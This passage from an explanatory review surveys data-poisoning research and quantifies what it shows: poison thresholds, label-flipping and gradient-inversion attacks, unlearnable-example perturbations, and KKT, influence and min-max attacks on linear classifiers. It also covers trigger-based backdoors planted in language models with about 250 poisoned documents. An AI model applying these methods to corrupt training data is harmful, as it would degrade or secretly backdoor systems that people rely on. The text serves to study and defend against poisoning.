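The accuracy drops at 3% all occur far below the targets' thresholds. The next table compares Gradient Canceling's drops at that ratio with the drops that would result if training reached the target model exactly. The τ(c) column gives the proven minimum, calculated from the published τ(2) values with the multi-class formula.

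| Model | τ(2) | τ(c) | Drop of the target model | Drop at ε = 0.03 | Fraction of the target's drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 1.15 | 0.29 | 70.87 | 22.97 | 32% |
| Fully connected network | 2.48 | 0.63 | 20.03 | 6.10 | 30% |
| Convolutional network | 0.98 | 0.25 | 24.78 | 9.55 | 39% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 63% |
| ResNet-34 | 1.08 | 0.10 | 24.77 | 13.22 | 53% |

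The proven minimum poison fraction needed to make any of these targets a resting point of training is above 3%. Yet the attack achieved between 30% and 63% of the damage with 3%. Training stops partway to the target, where many test images near the decision boundary are already on the wrong side of it. A defender who calculates a threshold of 1 therefore shouldn't conclude that a 3% attack is harmless.

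Lu and colleagues also tested whether replacing clean examples with poison does more damage than adding poison to the full clean set. At a 3% poison ratio, replacing randomly chosen clean images increased the MNIST models' accuracy loss by at most a quarter of a percentage point. At that ratio, losing a few clean images adds little to the damage done by the poison.

The figures are for an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and clean data. Lu and colleagues retrained the models from one fixed random seed for every attack, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful. For Gradient Canceling's MNIST figures, they did not clip the poison to the range of real images.

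### A sudden jump between 10% and 15%

Three ratios are too few to show whether accuracy falls smoothly between them. The drop was abrupt in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, where flipping 5% or 10% of the attack labels did no measurable harm to an intrusion detector, but flipping 15% made it miss 38.7% of attacks.

The detector has to distinguish traffic that floods a network from harmless traffic. The researchers compressed 78 features of each connection into four numbers and fed these to a small quantum circuit with 24 parameters, trained in simulation. The training pool contained 2,000 connections, 1,134 of them attacks. The researchers relabeled some attacks as harmless before setting aside 400 connections for choosing the best of five training runs, so the false labels also affected that choice.

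The percentages refer to attack labels, so the table also gives the flips as a share of all 2,000 connections in the pool.

| Attack labels flipped | Share of the pool | Mean accuracy, five runs | Attacks missed by the chosen run | False alarms by the chosen run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 56 (5%) | 2.8% | 86.8% ± 8.3 | 0% | 11.1% |
| 113 (10%) | 5.7% | 90.2% ± 8.8 | 0% | 5.1% |
| 170 (15%) | 8.5% | 76.4% ± 0.8 | 38.7% | 2.8% |

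Without poison, the five runs averaged 85.5% accuracy and the chosen run scored 92.2%. The test set had 284 attacks and 216 harmless connections, so the last two columns imply accuracies of about 95%, 98% and 77% for the chosen runs. If anything, flipping a few labels seems to have raised accuracy slightly.

A boundary that moves steadily could produce this pattern. Relabeling attacks as harmless pushes the boundary toward the attacks. At the lower rates the detector's only errors were false alarms, and moving the boundary that way removes some of them. The detector starts to miss real attacks only after the boundary has moved further, and if many attacks have similar features, it will miss many at once. In the red and blue example from the first section, which is an extreme case, all the clean points of one colour were in the same place, so one more poisoned point took accuracy from 100%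 to zero.

Another possibility is that the false labels kept training from reaching the better of two solutions. The unpoisoned runs fell into two groups, with accuracies near 92% and near 75% and none in between. At 15% poisoning, all five runs finished close to 76%, similar to the lower group.

The model's small size matters more to this result than quantum computing, which probably has little to do with it, since the training ran in simulation and the model is just a small function of four inputs. A classifier with 24 parameters cannot memorise 170 false labels one by one, so it has to move its whole boundary, whereas a large network can often fit wrong labels without changing its predictions elsewhere. The flips also all went in the same direction, and random flips between classes would partly cancel out. The researchers warn that their results come from one dataset, one two-class task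 and one small circuit, so there is no reason to expect the jump at 15% elsewhere. They tested nothing between 10% and 15%, so even here the jump could be anywhere in that range. Similar studies should test closely spaced ratios, because an attack that does nothing at one ratio may do a lot at the next.

### New poison at every training step

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker finishes the poison before the final training run begins. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, let the attacker add new poison at every training step. They report that as little as 1% poison can reduce a neural network to random-level performance, or about 10% accuracy on their CIFAR-10 task. No neural network result in the tables above comes close to that.

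The attack repeats the following steps throughout training:

1. Read the model's current weights.
2. Estimate the clean gradient from a separate set of images like the victim's.
3. Work out a malicious gradient, for instance one that would make the next update raise the loss.
4. Search for images and labels whose own gradient at the current weights is as close as possible to the malicious one.
5. Add them to the batch of examples that the victim is about to train on.

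The fourth step is called gradient inversion. Earlier researchers used it to attack privacy by reconstructing someone's training images from the gradients those images produced. A solution always exists in that setting because the gradient came from real images, but a malicious gradient may match no image, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, far fewer than the network has weights. Bouaziz and colleagues found that data poisoning was less effective overall than sending malicious gradients directly.

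With one poison for every 99 clean examples, the poison's gradient must be 99 times as large as the average clean gradient to cancel it. That average is easier to match because clean gradients point in many directions and partly cancel each other, and they also shrink as the model fits the clean data.

The attacker needs to know the weights at every step, the rule for updating them and how the victim combines gradients, but not the clean batch. A participant in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model and regularly receive its current weights, might have roughly this access, but someone who leaves images on the web for a scraper does not.

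The 1% is a share of each batch, so it is hard to compare with the ratios above. Suppose a victim trains for 100 passes over 50,000 clean images, in batches of 99 clean images and one new poisoned image. Over the whole run, the attacker supplies about 50,500 different poisoned images, slightly more than the number of clean ones. The reachability threshold does not rule out such an attack, because it applies to training that converges on a fixed dataset, and here the data change at every step.

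### Does the number or the fraction of poisons matter?

The threshold τ is a ratio. Doubling the clean data doubles the clean gradient, so the attacker needs twice as much poison to cancel it. In the red and blue example, the attacker needs 19 red-labeled points at x = 4 to defeat 50 clean points, 38 to defeat 100, and 375,001 to defeat a million.

In practice, poisoning a constant fraction of the training set may not be enough to do the same damage as the set grows. In 2022, Lu and colleagues ran two older attacks on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, keeping the poison ratio at 3% while increasing the size of the training set. The attacks did less damage when the set was larger. The same ratio is therefore likely to do less damage to a full dataset than large effects measured on a few hundred training examples suggest.

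For backdoors, the evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 of these documents, but not when trained on 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

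Souly and colleagues call this a denial-of-service attack, but it is a backdoor rather than an availability attack, because the models still write normally when the trigger is absent. Further experiments with a 6.9-billion-parameter model gave similar results, using a trigger that made the model switch from English to German and poison shares from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. But packing many into the same batch made each one count for less, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

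Adding a second input, s, to the red and blue model shows why a trigger can work this way. This input is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and it has its own weight v. The model now predicts blue when wx + vs is positive. The attacker adds a few points from the middle of the blue cloud, each with the trigger present and a red label.

Every clean point has s = 0, so it contributes nothing to the gradient for v. The poisoned points alone determine which way v moves, and at any given w, ten of them have the same effect on v's gradient among 50 million clean points as among 50. Once v is negative enough, the model classifies any blue point with the trigger as red, but its predictions for ordinary points barely change. To raise the error on ordinary points, the attacker would have to reverse w, and every clean point contributes a gradient that opposes that change.

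In real networks, the weights that respond to a trigger also take part in other predictions, and when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. A penalty on large weights can also make the poisoned fraction matter. If training minimises the average loss plus such a penalty, adding clean data reduces the influence of ten poisons on that average, while the penalty pulls v toward zero as strongly as before. Experiments have found that the number of poisons needed is nearly constant for models up to 13 billion parameters, but there is no general proof of this.

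Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured what similar poison does to a language model's performance on ordinary text. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with chat messages in which a trigger came before gibberish or a French translation. They deliberately used larger poison shares than backdoor studies do, because they wanted to measure general degradation. Their measure was perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next word. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, compared with an unpoisoned model, approximately followed

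$$\Delta \approx C\lambda^{a}$$

where λ is the poisoned share of the training text. So general degradation depends on the fraction, though C and a also changed with model size and during training.

Surprisingly, the exponent a was not a whole number. A small share λ of poison normally shifts the best-fitting weights by an amount proportional to λ. Near its minimum, the clean loss rises roughly in proportion to the square of that shift. That would make a equal to 2, so halving the poison would reduce the damage to a quarter.

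To explain other exponents, Halder and colleagues solved a simplified regression problem in which each example gives information about only one weight and a few examples are far more informative than the rest. The learner caps the influence of extreme examples, at the level that best balances lost information against exposure to poison. The damage then depends on how many clean examples there are for each weight:

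- When there are only a few, a single poison can outweigh all of them. Most weights receive no poison, but those that do end up badly wrong, and λ determines how many are hit.
- When there are many, every weight receives some poison, but the clean examples dilute it.

The damage depends on the poison share, λ, and on a number q that describes how quickly extreme examples become rare. It grows as λ^(q/(q+2)) when clean examples are scarce and as λ^(2−2/q) when they are plentiful. For q = 2 the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the poison share by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. The mathematics is exact for this simplified problem, but applying it to language models requires assumptions that Halder and colleagues have not established.

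They do not use the model to explain backdoors, but a rare trigger looks like an extreme version of the scarce case, because no clean example contains it. Overall accuracy is closer to the ample case, since a large clean dataset has many examples relevant to every common kind of input.

Many attacks fall between these extremes, and for them it is most useful to compare the number of poisoned examples with the number of clean examples that counteract them. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, for example, the trucks relabeled as cars made up only 0.5% of all labels but roughly one in six truck labels.

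## Why do attacks that only perturb existing images need almost the whole training set?

The images that a perturbation attack leaves unchanged counteract it, and a small fraction of the training set is enough to do so. On CIFAR-10, attacks that cut a network's accuracy to 10–30% when they perturb all 50,000 training images leave it above 80% when 5,000 images stay clean. An attack's coverage is the share of training images it perturbs, which is the same as the poison share λ.

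### Unlearnable examples and shortcuts

Perturbation attacks usually change each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice. When a data owner uses them to protect published images, researchers call the perturbed images "unlearnable examples". The data owner is then the attacker, and whoever scrapes the images is the victim. The victim trains on perturbed images but needs the classifier to work on ordinary ones.

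The error-minimising method alternates between training a surrogate model and adjusting each image's perturbation to lower the surrogate's loss. The loss on each image is then so low that training on it barely changes the model. The error-maximising method starts from a trained model and perturbs each image until the model misclassifies it, leaving its correct label unchanged.

These methods pull the loss in opposite directions, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that their perturbations are all easy to classify. They separated the perturbations from the images and gave each one its image's label. A linear classifier could fit at least 91.5% of the perturbations from every method they tried, but only 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images. A network can therefore lower its loss by learning the perturbations, without learning what a truck or a bird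 looks like. This is shortcut learning, like recognising cows by the grass behind them.

Yu and colleagues tested whether a shortcut is enough for an attack by generating random patterns, clustered around a different point for each class, without looking at any images. Generating them took less than three seconds. A ResNet-18 trained on images with these patterns added scored 13.54% on clean test images, little better than guessing, while one trained on clean data scored 94.69%.

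In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) designed perturbations with a linear surrogate and trained a ResNet-18 on the perturbed images. To test what the network had learned, they added randomly chosen training perturbations to clean test images. The network predicted the class that the perturbation came from 96.36% of the time, whatever the image showed. In the same test, the rate was only 17.97% for a network trained with a more elaborate error-minimising attack, so not every attack works through a pattern that can be moved from one image to another.

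### What the clean images change

The red and blue model from the first section can show why clean images matter if we add a second input, s, which is +1 for perturbed blue points, −1 for perturbed red ones and 0 for clean points. Suppose training has already raised the weight on s to 5 while w, the weight on the real feature, is still zero. The model now classifies perturbed points correctly and with high confidence, so each one's contribution to the gradient for w is multiplied by only 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.0067, while the factor for a clean point is still 0.5.

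If 90 of 100 points are perturbed, together they contribute 0.6 to the gradient from which the model learns the real feature. The ten clean points contribute 5, almost nine-tenths of the total.

This small model would eventually learn w even at full coverage, because the tiny remaining gradient still points toward w. A deep network has to build its features over many steps, which is probably why it can keep relying on the shortcut.

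Liu and colleagues give a more general argument. Let α be the coverage, η the learning rate, and L_c and L_u the average losses on the clean and perturbed images. One small training step changes the clean loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\left[(1-\alpha)\,\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u\right]$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the last term is zero. The network then learns from the clean images as if they were the whole training set, but with the learning rate multiplied by 1 − α. At 90% coverage, it learns from them at a tenth of the speed, which the victim can make up for by training long enough.

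The gradients are nearly perpendicular for only part of training. Liu and colleagues measured the angle between them for eight attacks, in networks trained only on perturbed images. After the first pass through the data, the cosine was above 0.99 for five of the attacks, so the network was learning nearly the same things from perturbed images as it would have from clean ones. After ten passes, the cosine was within 0.1 of zero for all eight. If anything, the early similarity makes the attacks look weaker. But the measurements do not cover mixed training sets, and the formula describes the loss on clean training images, not on test images.

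### Accuracy at 80%, 90% and 95% coverage

*Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) measured how quickly perturbation attacks weaken as the share of training images perturbed falls below 100%. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which was 95.5% with clean training data.

| Attack | 100% coverage | 95% | 90% | 80% |
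|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Error-minimising | 18.9 | 75.6 | 82.2 | 87.6 |
| Error-maximising, toward a chosen wrong class | 9.2 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 89.8 |
| Error-maximising, toward any wrong class | 29.7 | 84.2 | 89.2 | 91.2 |

Leaving just 2,500 images clean raised accuracy by 54 to 73 points. The attacks weakened in the same way against SimCLR, which learns features from images without using their labels. Its accuracy was 32–52% when every training image was perturbed and 80–86% when 80% of them were, compared with 91.3% on clean data.

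### The clean-remainder baseline

The error-minimising attack at 90% coverage appears to cost the victim 13 points. But a victim with only 5,000 clean images and nothing else would also do worse than one with 50,000. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs a second model trained on the clean remainder alone. Wang and colleagues don't report one, but Yu and colleagues do, for three attacks on CIFAR-10:

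| Coverage | Clean remainder alone | Plus error-minimising images | Plus error-maximising images | Plus images with synthetic patterns |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 93.9 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 50% | 92.4 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| 80% | 86.5 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 86.3 |
| 90% | 82.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 85.7 |

Adding the synthetic patterns to 90% of the training set (45,000 images) reduces accuracy by 9 points compared with fully clean training. Deleting those images would reduce it by 12 points, so the victim model is about 3 points more accurate with the perturbed images than without them.

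The 9-point drop is a real loss for a victim who would otherwise have had 50,000 good images, but it comes from missing good data. A victim who already has the clean remainder loses nothing by adding the perturbed images. A data owner can count this as success, since the victim gains almost nothing from the owner's pictures. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that part of a training set can still be made unlearnable. The same result is a failure for an attacker who wants to ruin the classifier.

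Newer attacks still need almost the whole training set. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) tests six attacks, including its own, with 10% to 90% of the training images perturbed. At each of nine levels, it compares a model trained on all the images with one trained on only the clean ones. The model trained on all the images was more accurate in 49 of the 54 comparisons and at most 1.1 points less accurate in the other five. When every image was perturbed, all six attacks brought accuracy below 17%.

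A difference of one point means little here. Liu and colleagues retrained the baseline for each attack they studied, and with half of CIFAR-10 it reached 81.87% in one comparison and 88.59% in another. The training procedure also matters. With 5,000 clean images, Liu and colleagues' baseline scored about 70%, while Yu and colleagues' scored 82.6%. Borrowing a baseline from another paper is therefore risky, and Wang and colleagues' 82.2% could be above or below the right baseline.

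Liu and colleagues also estimated how much perturbed images help the victim's classifier. Adding 45,000 of them to 5,000 clean images improved accuracy less than adding another 5,000 clean images would have.

The victim can also get real features from outside the training set. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) tests attacks on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Even when every training image was perturbed, four of five older attacks left its accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 50%, and one of them left it at 82.72%. When that attack perturbed 90% of the images, the network reached 82.97%, compared with 67.57% when trained on the clean 10% alone, so the images meant to be unlearnable added about 15 points. The paper's own attack, designed for pretrained networks, reduced accuracy to 14.40% when it perturbed every image, but when it perturbed 90% of them, the network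 still did better than with the clean images alone.

### An attack designed for partial coverage

Yu and Sakuma design their perturbations for a victim who also has clean images. They train two copies of a surrogate model side by side, both on a set of clean images. The first copy also trains on the attacker's images with random false labels, while the second trains on them with correct labels and perturbations. At each training step, the method adjusts the perturbations to bring the second copy's weights closer to the first's. The perturbed images are meant to have the same effect as wrong labels, so the attack, like Gradient Canceling, aims for a chosen bad model.

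The table gives the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker does not know which clean images the victim has. Accuracy with a fully clean training set was 94.2%.

| Largest change to a colour value | 20% coverage | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8/255 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 16/255 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25/255 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

At the usual perturbation size of 8/255, the attack is no better than the others. The large drops in accuracy require perturbations about three times as big, which are easier to see. But the larger size alone doesn't explain the drops. Yu and Sakuma also ran rival attacks at 25/255, except one whose size they could not set directly, and at 80% coverage the rivals left accuracy between 86.4% and 93.8%.

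Yu and Sakuma measured clean accuracy on a model trained on the whole clean dataset, so the 34-point drop at 80% coverage includes the effect of having fewer clean images. When the attacker knew the victim's clean images, accuracy at 80% coverage was 57.8%. The lowest accuracy that Liu and colleagues report for training on only a fifth of CIFAR-10 is about 79%. The training procedures differ, but a gap of 21 points is much too large for missing data to explain. The perturbed images seem to damage what the network learns from the clean ones.

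### Perturbing whole classes

Yu and colleagues also perturbed every image in one, three or five randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-10 and left the other classes clean. The table gives their results for the synthetic patterns. The last column is an average calculated from the two before it, since all ten classes have the same number of test images.

| Classes perturbed | Coverage overall | Accuracy on clean classes | Accuracy on perturbed classes | Accuracy on all classes |
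|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 94.7 | 2.7 | 85.5 |
| 3 | 30% | 94.0 | 0.6 | 66.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 93.2 | 2.9 | 48.1 |

Error-minimising perturbations gave nearly the same results, with 94.6%, 93.9% and 93.8% on the clean classes and 2.4%, 1.1% and 3.1% on the perturbed ones.

The share of each class that is perturbed matters much more than the share of the whole training set. Perturbing 25,000 images spread at random over all ten classes left accuracy at 92.9%, while perturbing the same number in five complete classes lowered it to about 48%. Perturbing half the images at random leaves roughly 2,500 clean ones in every class, and even perturbing 90% leaves about 500, which is enough for the network to learn most of what distinguishes the class.

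The clean-remainder baseline here is a model trained without the five perturbed classes. It would never predict those classes, so it would score zero on them, only slightly worse than the 2.9% in the table. Perturbing a whole class does about as much damage as deleting it, but the victim still appears to have a full set of training images.

The network can still recognize the clean classes because it has to learn their real features. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 assigned test images from perturbed classes to other classes, but rarely assigned images from other classes to the perturbed ones. If only the bird images are perturbed, the network learns to label an image "bird" when it detects the perturbation. An ordinary photograph of a bird has no perturbation, so the network assigns it to the other class it most resembles.

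One person can use this effect without anyone else's cooperation. Yu and colleagues perturbed all the training photographs of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575 people. The network recognised those 50 people in 13.6% of their test photographs and everyone else in more than 80%. This protects individuals, but it is negligible as an availability attack because it affects only 0.5% of the people. It also depends on keeping clean photographs of the same people out of the training set, and an attacker who can only add images cannot remove the clean ones already there.

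## How is poison divided between classes when the classifier is linear?

An attacker who adds examples to a training set must also label them. When a linear classifier has two classes, positive and negative, the share of poisoned examples labeled positive describes how the poison is divided between them. The evidence comes from simple models and datasets, but *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that such models are still common in practice because they need few resources and are easy to use. Neural networks can also turn complicated data into features that a linear classifier separates well.

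### Two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that if a poison set makes a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression model learn particular weights, another set no larger than the first produces the same weights using only two distinct points. One is labeled positive and the other negative, and the attacker repeats each as often as necessary.

The theorem requires each class's permitted inputs to form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of them is also permitted. This holds for images whose pixels must stay between a minimum and a maximum brightness.

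At the trained weights, the gradients of the poison, the clean data and any regularisation sum to zero, so any poison set with the same total gradient at those weights produces the same weights. With the hinge loss of a support vector machine, an example with a margin above 1 has no gradient, and the attacker can leave it out. An example with a margin below 1 contributes −yx. A hundred positive-labelled poisons with margins below 1 therefore contribute −100 times their average position, and so do 100 copies of a single point at that average. The average is a permitted input because the set of permitted inputs is convex, and its margin is also below 1.

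The attacker can merge the negative-labeled poisons in the same way, but may not be able to merge the two groups with each other. A positive-labeled point has the same gradient as a negative-labeled point at x only if it lies at −x, which may not be a permitted input.

With logistic loss, the average must be weighted because an example's gradient shrinks as the model fits it better. Suppose there is one feature with weight 1, and the attacker has 100 positive-labeled poisons at x = 0 and 100 at x = 2. Their weighting factors are 0.5 and 0.119, so the poisons push the weight up by 100 × 2 × 0.119 = 23.8, and their weighted average position is 0.385. Each copy there pushes the weight up by 0.156, so 153 copies can replace the original 200 points. Koh and colleagues proved that such a replacement never needs more copies than there were original points.

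The poison set may still be larger than necessary, because the theorem preserves a set's effect without minimizing its size. In this example, 86 copies at x = 1.28, the most efficient margin for logistic loss, would supply the same push.

An attacker may still need many poisoned examples even if they all lie at just two positions, because each copy can cancel only a limited part of the clean gradient. With 25,000 clean examples and a poison ratio of 3%, the attacker adds up to 750 poisoned examples.

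Text data do not quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The classifiers that Koh and colleagues attacked take word counts as inputs. These counts must be whole numbers, but a weighted average of two emails may contain a word 1.3 times. They therefore find a position with fractional counts and then round each count at random, so that 1.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3. This keeps each count the same on average but scatters the copies around the intended position.

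### How the permitted inputs determine the mix

Suppose an attacker adds 30 poisons per 1,000 clean examples. To hold the target weights in place, the poison must push up the weight on one feature by 0.05 per clean example, or 50 in total. With the hinge loss, a positive-labeled poison inside the margin pushes this weight up by its value on the feature, and a negative-labeled one pushes it up by minus its value. Suppose that positive-labeled inputs can have values up to 1, while negative-labeled inputs can go down to −2. If n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive-labeled and negative-labeled poisons, the attacker needs

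$$n_+ + 2n_- \ge 50, \qquad n_+ + n_- = 30$$

and subtracting the second from the first gives n₋ ≥ 20. At least 20 of the 30 poisons must have the negative label.

| Positive-labeled | Negative-labeled | Largest push per clean example |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 30 | 0.060 |

The mix of labels also affects how many poisons the attacker needs. For this feature alone, the attacker needs 25 poisons if all are labeled negative, 34 if the labels are split evenly, and 50 if all are labeled positive. Negative labels are better here only because the negative class allows more extreme inputs in the useful direction. If the limits were 2 and −1 instead, positive labels would be better.

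A real classifier has many features, and the poison must balance all of them at once. The classifier often also has an intercept, a constant added to every score. The intercept acts like a feature that equals 1 for every example, so each poisoned example inside the margin pushes it up by 1 if labeled positive or down by 1 if labeled negative, regardless of the example's other features.

Suppose that, under the target weights, 40 positive and 26 negative clean examples lie inside the margin. Together they push the intercept up by 14, so the poison must push it down by 14, which takes 14 more negative examples than positive ones. A set of 30 poisoned examples would therefore have 22 negative and 8 positive. This mix also satisfies the first requirement, since 8 + 2 × 22 = 52.

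In this case the target determines the split, so the attacker has no choice. The attacker has more freedom if the model has no intercept, or if the intercept is regularised, because the penalty then offsets some of the push. Poisons exactly on the edge of the margin also allow some freedom, because the hinge loss has a corner there and each poison can exert any push from zero to the full amount. Attackers therefore usually have to find a good split by other means, especially if they expect training not to reach the target.

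### The influence attack

Koh and colleagues developed three attacks, which differ in how they divide the poison between classes. Let ε₊ and ε₋ be the numbers of positive-labeled and negative-labeled poisoned examples per clean example, so that ε₊ + ε₋ = ε.

The influence attack raises the victim's test loss directly. In each round, it retrains the model and estimates how a small change in each poisoned input would affect the test loss. It then moves the inputs to raise the loss, and if an input leaves the permitted set, the attack moves it to the nearest permitted point. The estimate uses an inverse matrix, like the one in TGDA. Because of the two-point theorem, the attack has to move only two points, however many copies of them the final poison set contains.

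This method can change a pixel value or word count gradually but not a label, so the attacker must decide beforehand how to split the poison between classes. Koh and colleagues describe a grid search over evenly spaced values of the fraction of poison labeled positive. For the version with two points, however, their implementation notes set that fraction to 1 − p, where p is the fraction of clean data that is positive.

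*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) reports that about 30% of the clean emails in Enron, a dataset for training spam filters, are spam. The rule therefore labels about 70% of the poison as spam, or 87 of 124 examples at a 3% ratio. Random label flipping would give the same mix on average, since about 70% of randomly chosen emails are legitimate and would be relabeled as spam. The rule does not account for how far each class's permitted inputs extend, which decided the best mix in the worked example.

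### The KKT attack

The KKT attack is the one that Gradient Canceling refines, and it likewise looks for poison that cancels the clean gradient at chosen target parameters. Its name refers to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which any solution of a constrained optimisation problem must normally satisfy. On Enron, the attack works as follows:

1. Train models on the clean data plus copies of some test examples with flipped labels. Varying the number of copies and the choice of examples gives 99 candidate targets.
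2. Discard any candidate that has both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another one. This leaves 48.
3. For each remaining target, try seven splits, from all positive labels to all negative labels.
4. For each split, find the best position for each of the two points.
5. Train a model on each resulting poison set and keep the set that gives the highest test error.

With 48 targets and seven splits, there are 336 problems to solve in the fourth step. Each one minimises

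$$\big\lVert g - \varepsilon_+ x_+ + \varepsilon_- x_- + \rho\,\theta \big\rVert^2$$

where g is the average clean gradient at the target weights θ, x₊ and x₋ are the two positions, and ρ is the strength of regularisation. Both points must also lie inside the margin. In this form, the problem is not convex if the shares and positions all vary, because they multiply each other. Once the attacker fixes the shares, it becomes convex and a standard solver can find the best positions.

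The attacker could avoid the grid by treating each product, such as ε₊x₊, as a single variable, which makes the problem convex in the shares and positions together. But this would find the split that cancels the gradient most completely, which does not always do the most damage. Koh and colleagues found that an attack that aimed for a very bad model and fell short could raise the error more than one that exactly reached a milder target. The grid accounts for this because the attacker tests the retrained model at every split.

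### The min-max attack

In the min-max attack, the split between classes results from the choice of individual points. Steinhardt and colleagues introduced the original version, which replaces the test loss in the attacker's objective with the training loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker then tries to raise the same loss that the victim tries to lower, which is much easier to handle than two different objectives.

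In each round, the attack finds the permitted input with the highest loss under the current model, first for the positive label and then for the negative one, and keeps the one with the higher loss. It then updates the model with one gradient step on the clean data and this point, with the point's gradient multiplied by ε. After some warm-up rounds, the attack adds each chosen point to the poison set until it has used the budget.

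In the worked example, suppose the weight on the feature is currently −0.5. A positive-labeled point at 1 has a hinge loss of 1.5 and a negative-labeled point at −2 has a loss of 2, so the attack adds the negative-labeled point. If the model has an intercept, adding several negative-labeled points in a row lowers its score for every input. This raises the loss of positive-labeled points until one of them has the highest loss, and the attack then adds that point instead.

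An attack can put all of its poison in one class. On MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, Steinhardt and colleagues' attack gave every poisoned example the negative label, and most of these examples lay close to a single point. The researchers note that this need not happen in general. A one-sided attack may also do little damage. Even at a poison ratio of 30%, no attack they tried raised the error on these digits above 4% against a filter that knew the true average of each class.

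The original version has a weakness at small ratios, where the point with the highest loss may be one that the victim never learns to fit. Such a point adds to the training loss but barely moves the decision boundary. Koh and colleagues therefore combined the attack with target parameters, allowing only points whose loss under those parameters is at most 0.25. Without this limit, a filter that removes badly fitted examples kept the error on Enron to 10.0%.

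Steinhardt and colleagues also studied a filter that calculates each class's average from the poisoned data, which violates the theorem's assumption that the permitted inputs are fixed. Against this filter, their attack may use up to four distinct points, two for each label. One point in each pair affects the classifier, while the other has no loss and only shifts the average that the filter uses.

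### More than two classes

A multiclass support vector machine has a separate set of weights for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its loss on an example compares the score of the labeled class with the highest score among the other classes. In digit classification, if a poisoned example is labeled 3 and the highest-scoring other class is 8, its gradient pushes the weights for 3 toward the input and the weights for 8 away from it, and does not change the weights for the other eight digits.

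The attacker can merge all the poisons that share both a label and a strongest rival. Each of the k labels has k − 1 possible rivals, so k(k − 1) distinct points are always enough. This gives 2 points for two classes, as before, and 90 for ten.

The grid search now has to divide the budget among 90 points instead of two. Splitting the budget into six equal parts gives the KKT attack's seven mixes when there are two points, but 869,107,785 mixes when there are 90. Trying them all at one second each would take more than 27 years, and no mix could put poison at more than six of the points. Searching only over the shares of the ten labels would leave 5,005 mixes, but it would not determine how to divide each label's poison among its nine rival classes.

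The min-max attack avoids this search. It tries each of the ten labels in every round, so the work per round grows in proportion to the number of classes.

### Results at a 3% poison ratio

Koh and colleagues tested support vector machines on Enron, ten-class MNIST, and IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model must classify as positive or negative. The attacker had complete knowledge, including of the test set. The victim filtered the data before training, and the errors below are for the filter that limited the damage most.

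| Dataset | Classes | Clean examples | Poisons at 3% | Error without poison | Highest error after an attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Enron | 2 | 4,137 | 124 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 2 | 25,000 | 750 | 11.9% | 29% |
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 1,800 | 7.5% | 13.7% |

On Enron, the min-max attack did the most damage, followed by the KKT attack with an error of 22.5% and the influence attack with 18.3%. The KKT attack took 27 seconds to reach an error of 17%, while the min-max attack took about 28 minutes and the influence attack nearly five hours. IMDB was too large for the influence attack. The original min-max attack had raised the error on IMDB to 23%, though against a filter that used the true class averages.

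Only the min-max attack was run on ten-class MNIST, where it lowered accuracy by 6.2 points. Gradient Canceling lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 23 points at the same poisoning ratio, but without a filter and with pixel values outside the normal range.

These experiments do not show how much the class mix contributed. For the KKT attack, Koh and colleagues report the error only for the best of the seven splits, and they do not give the mix that the min-max attack produced. The influence attack did less damage with its fixed rule, but it also searched for positions differently, so the rule may not be the reason.

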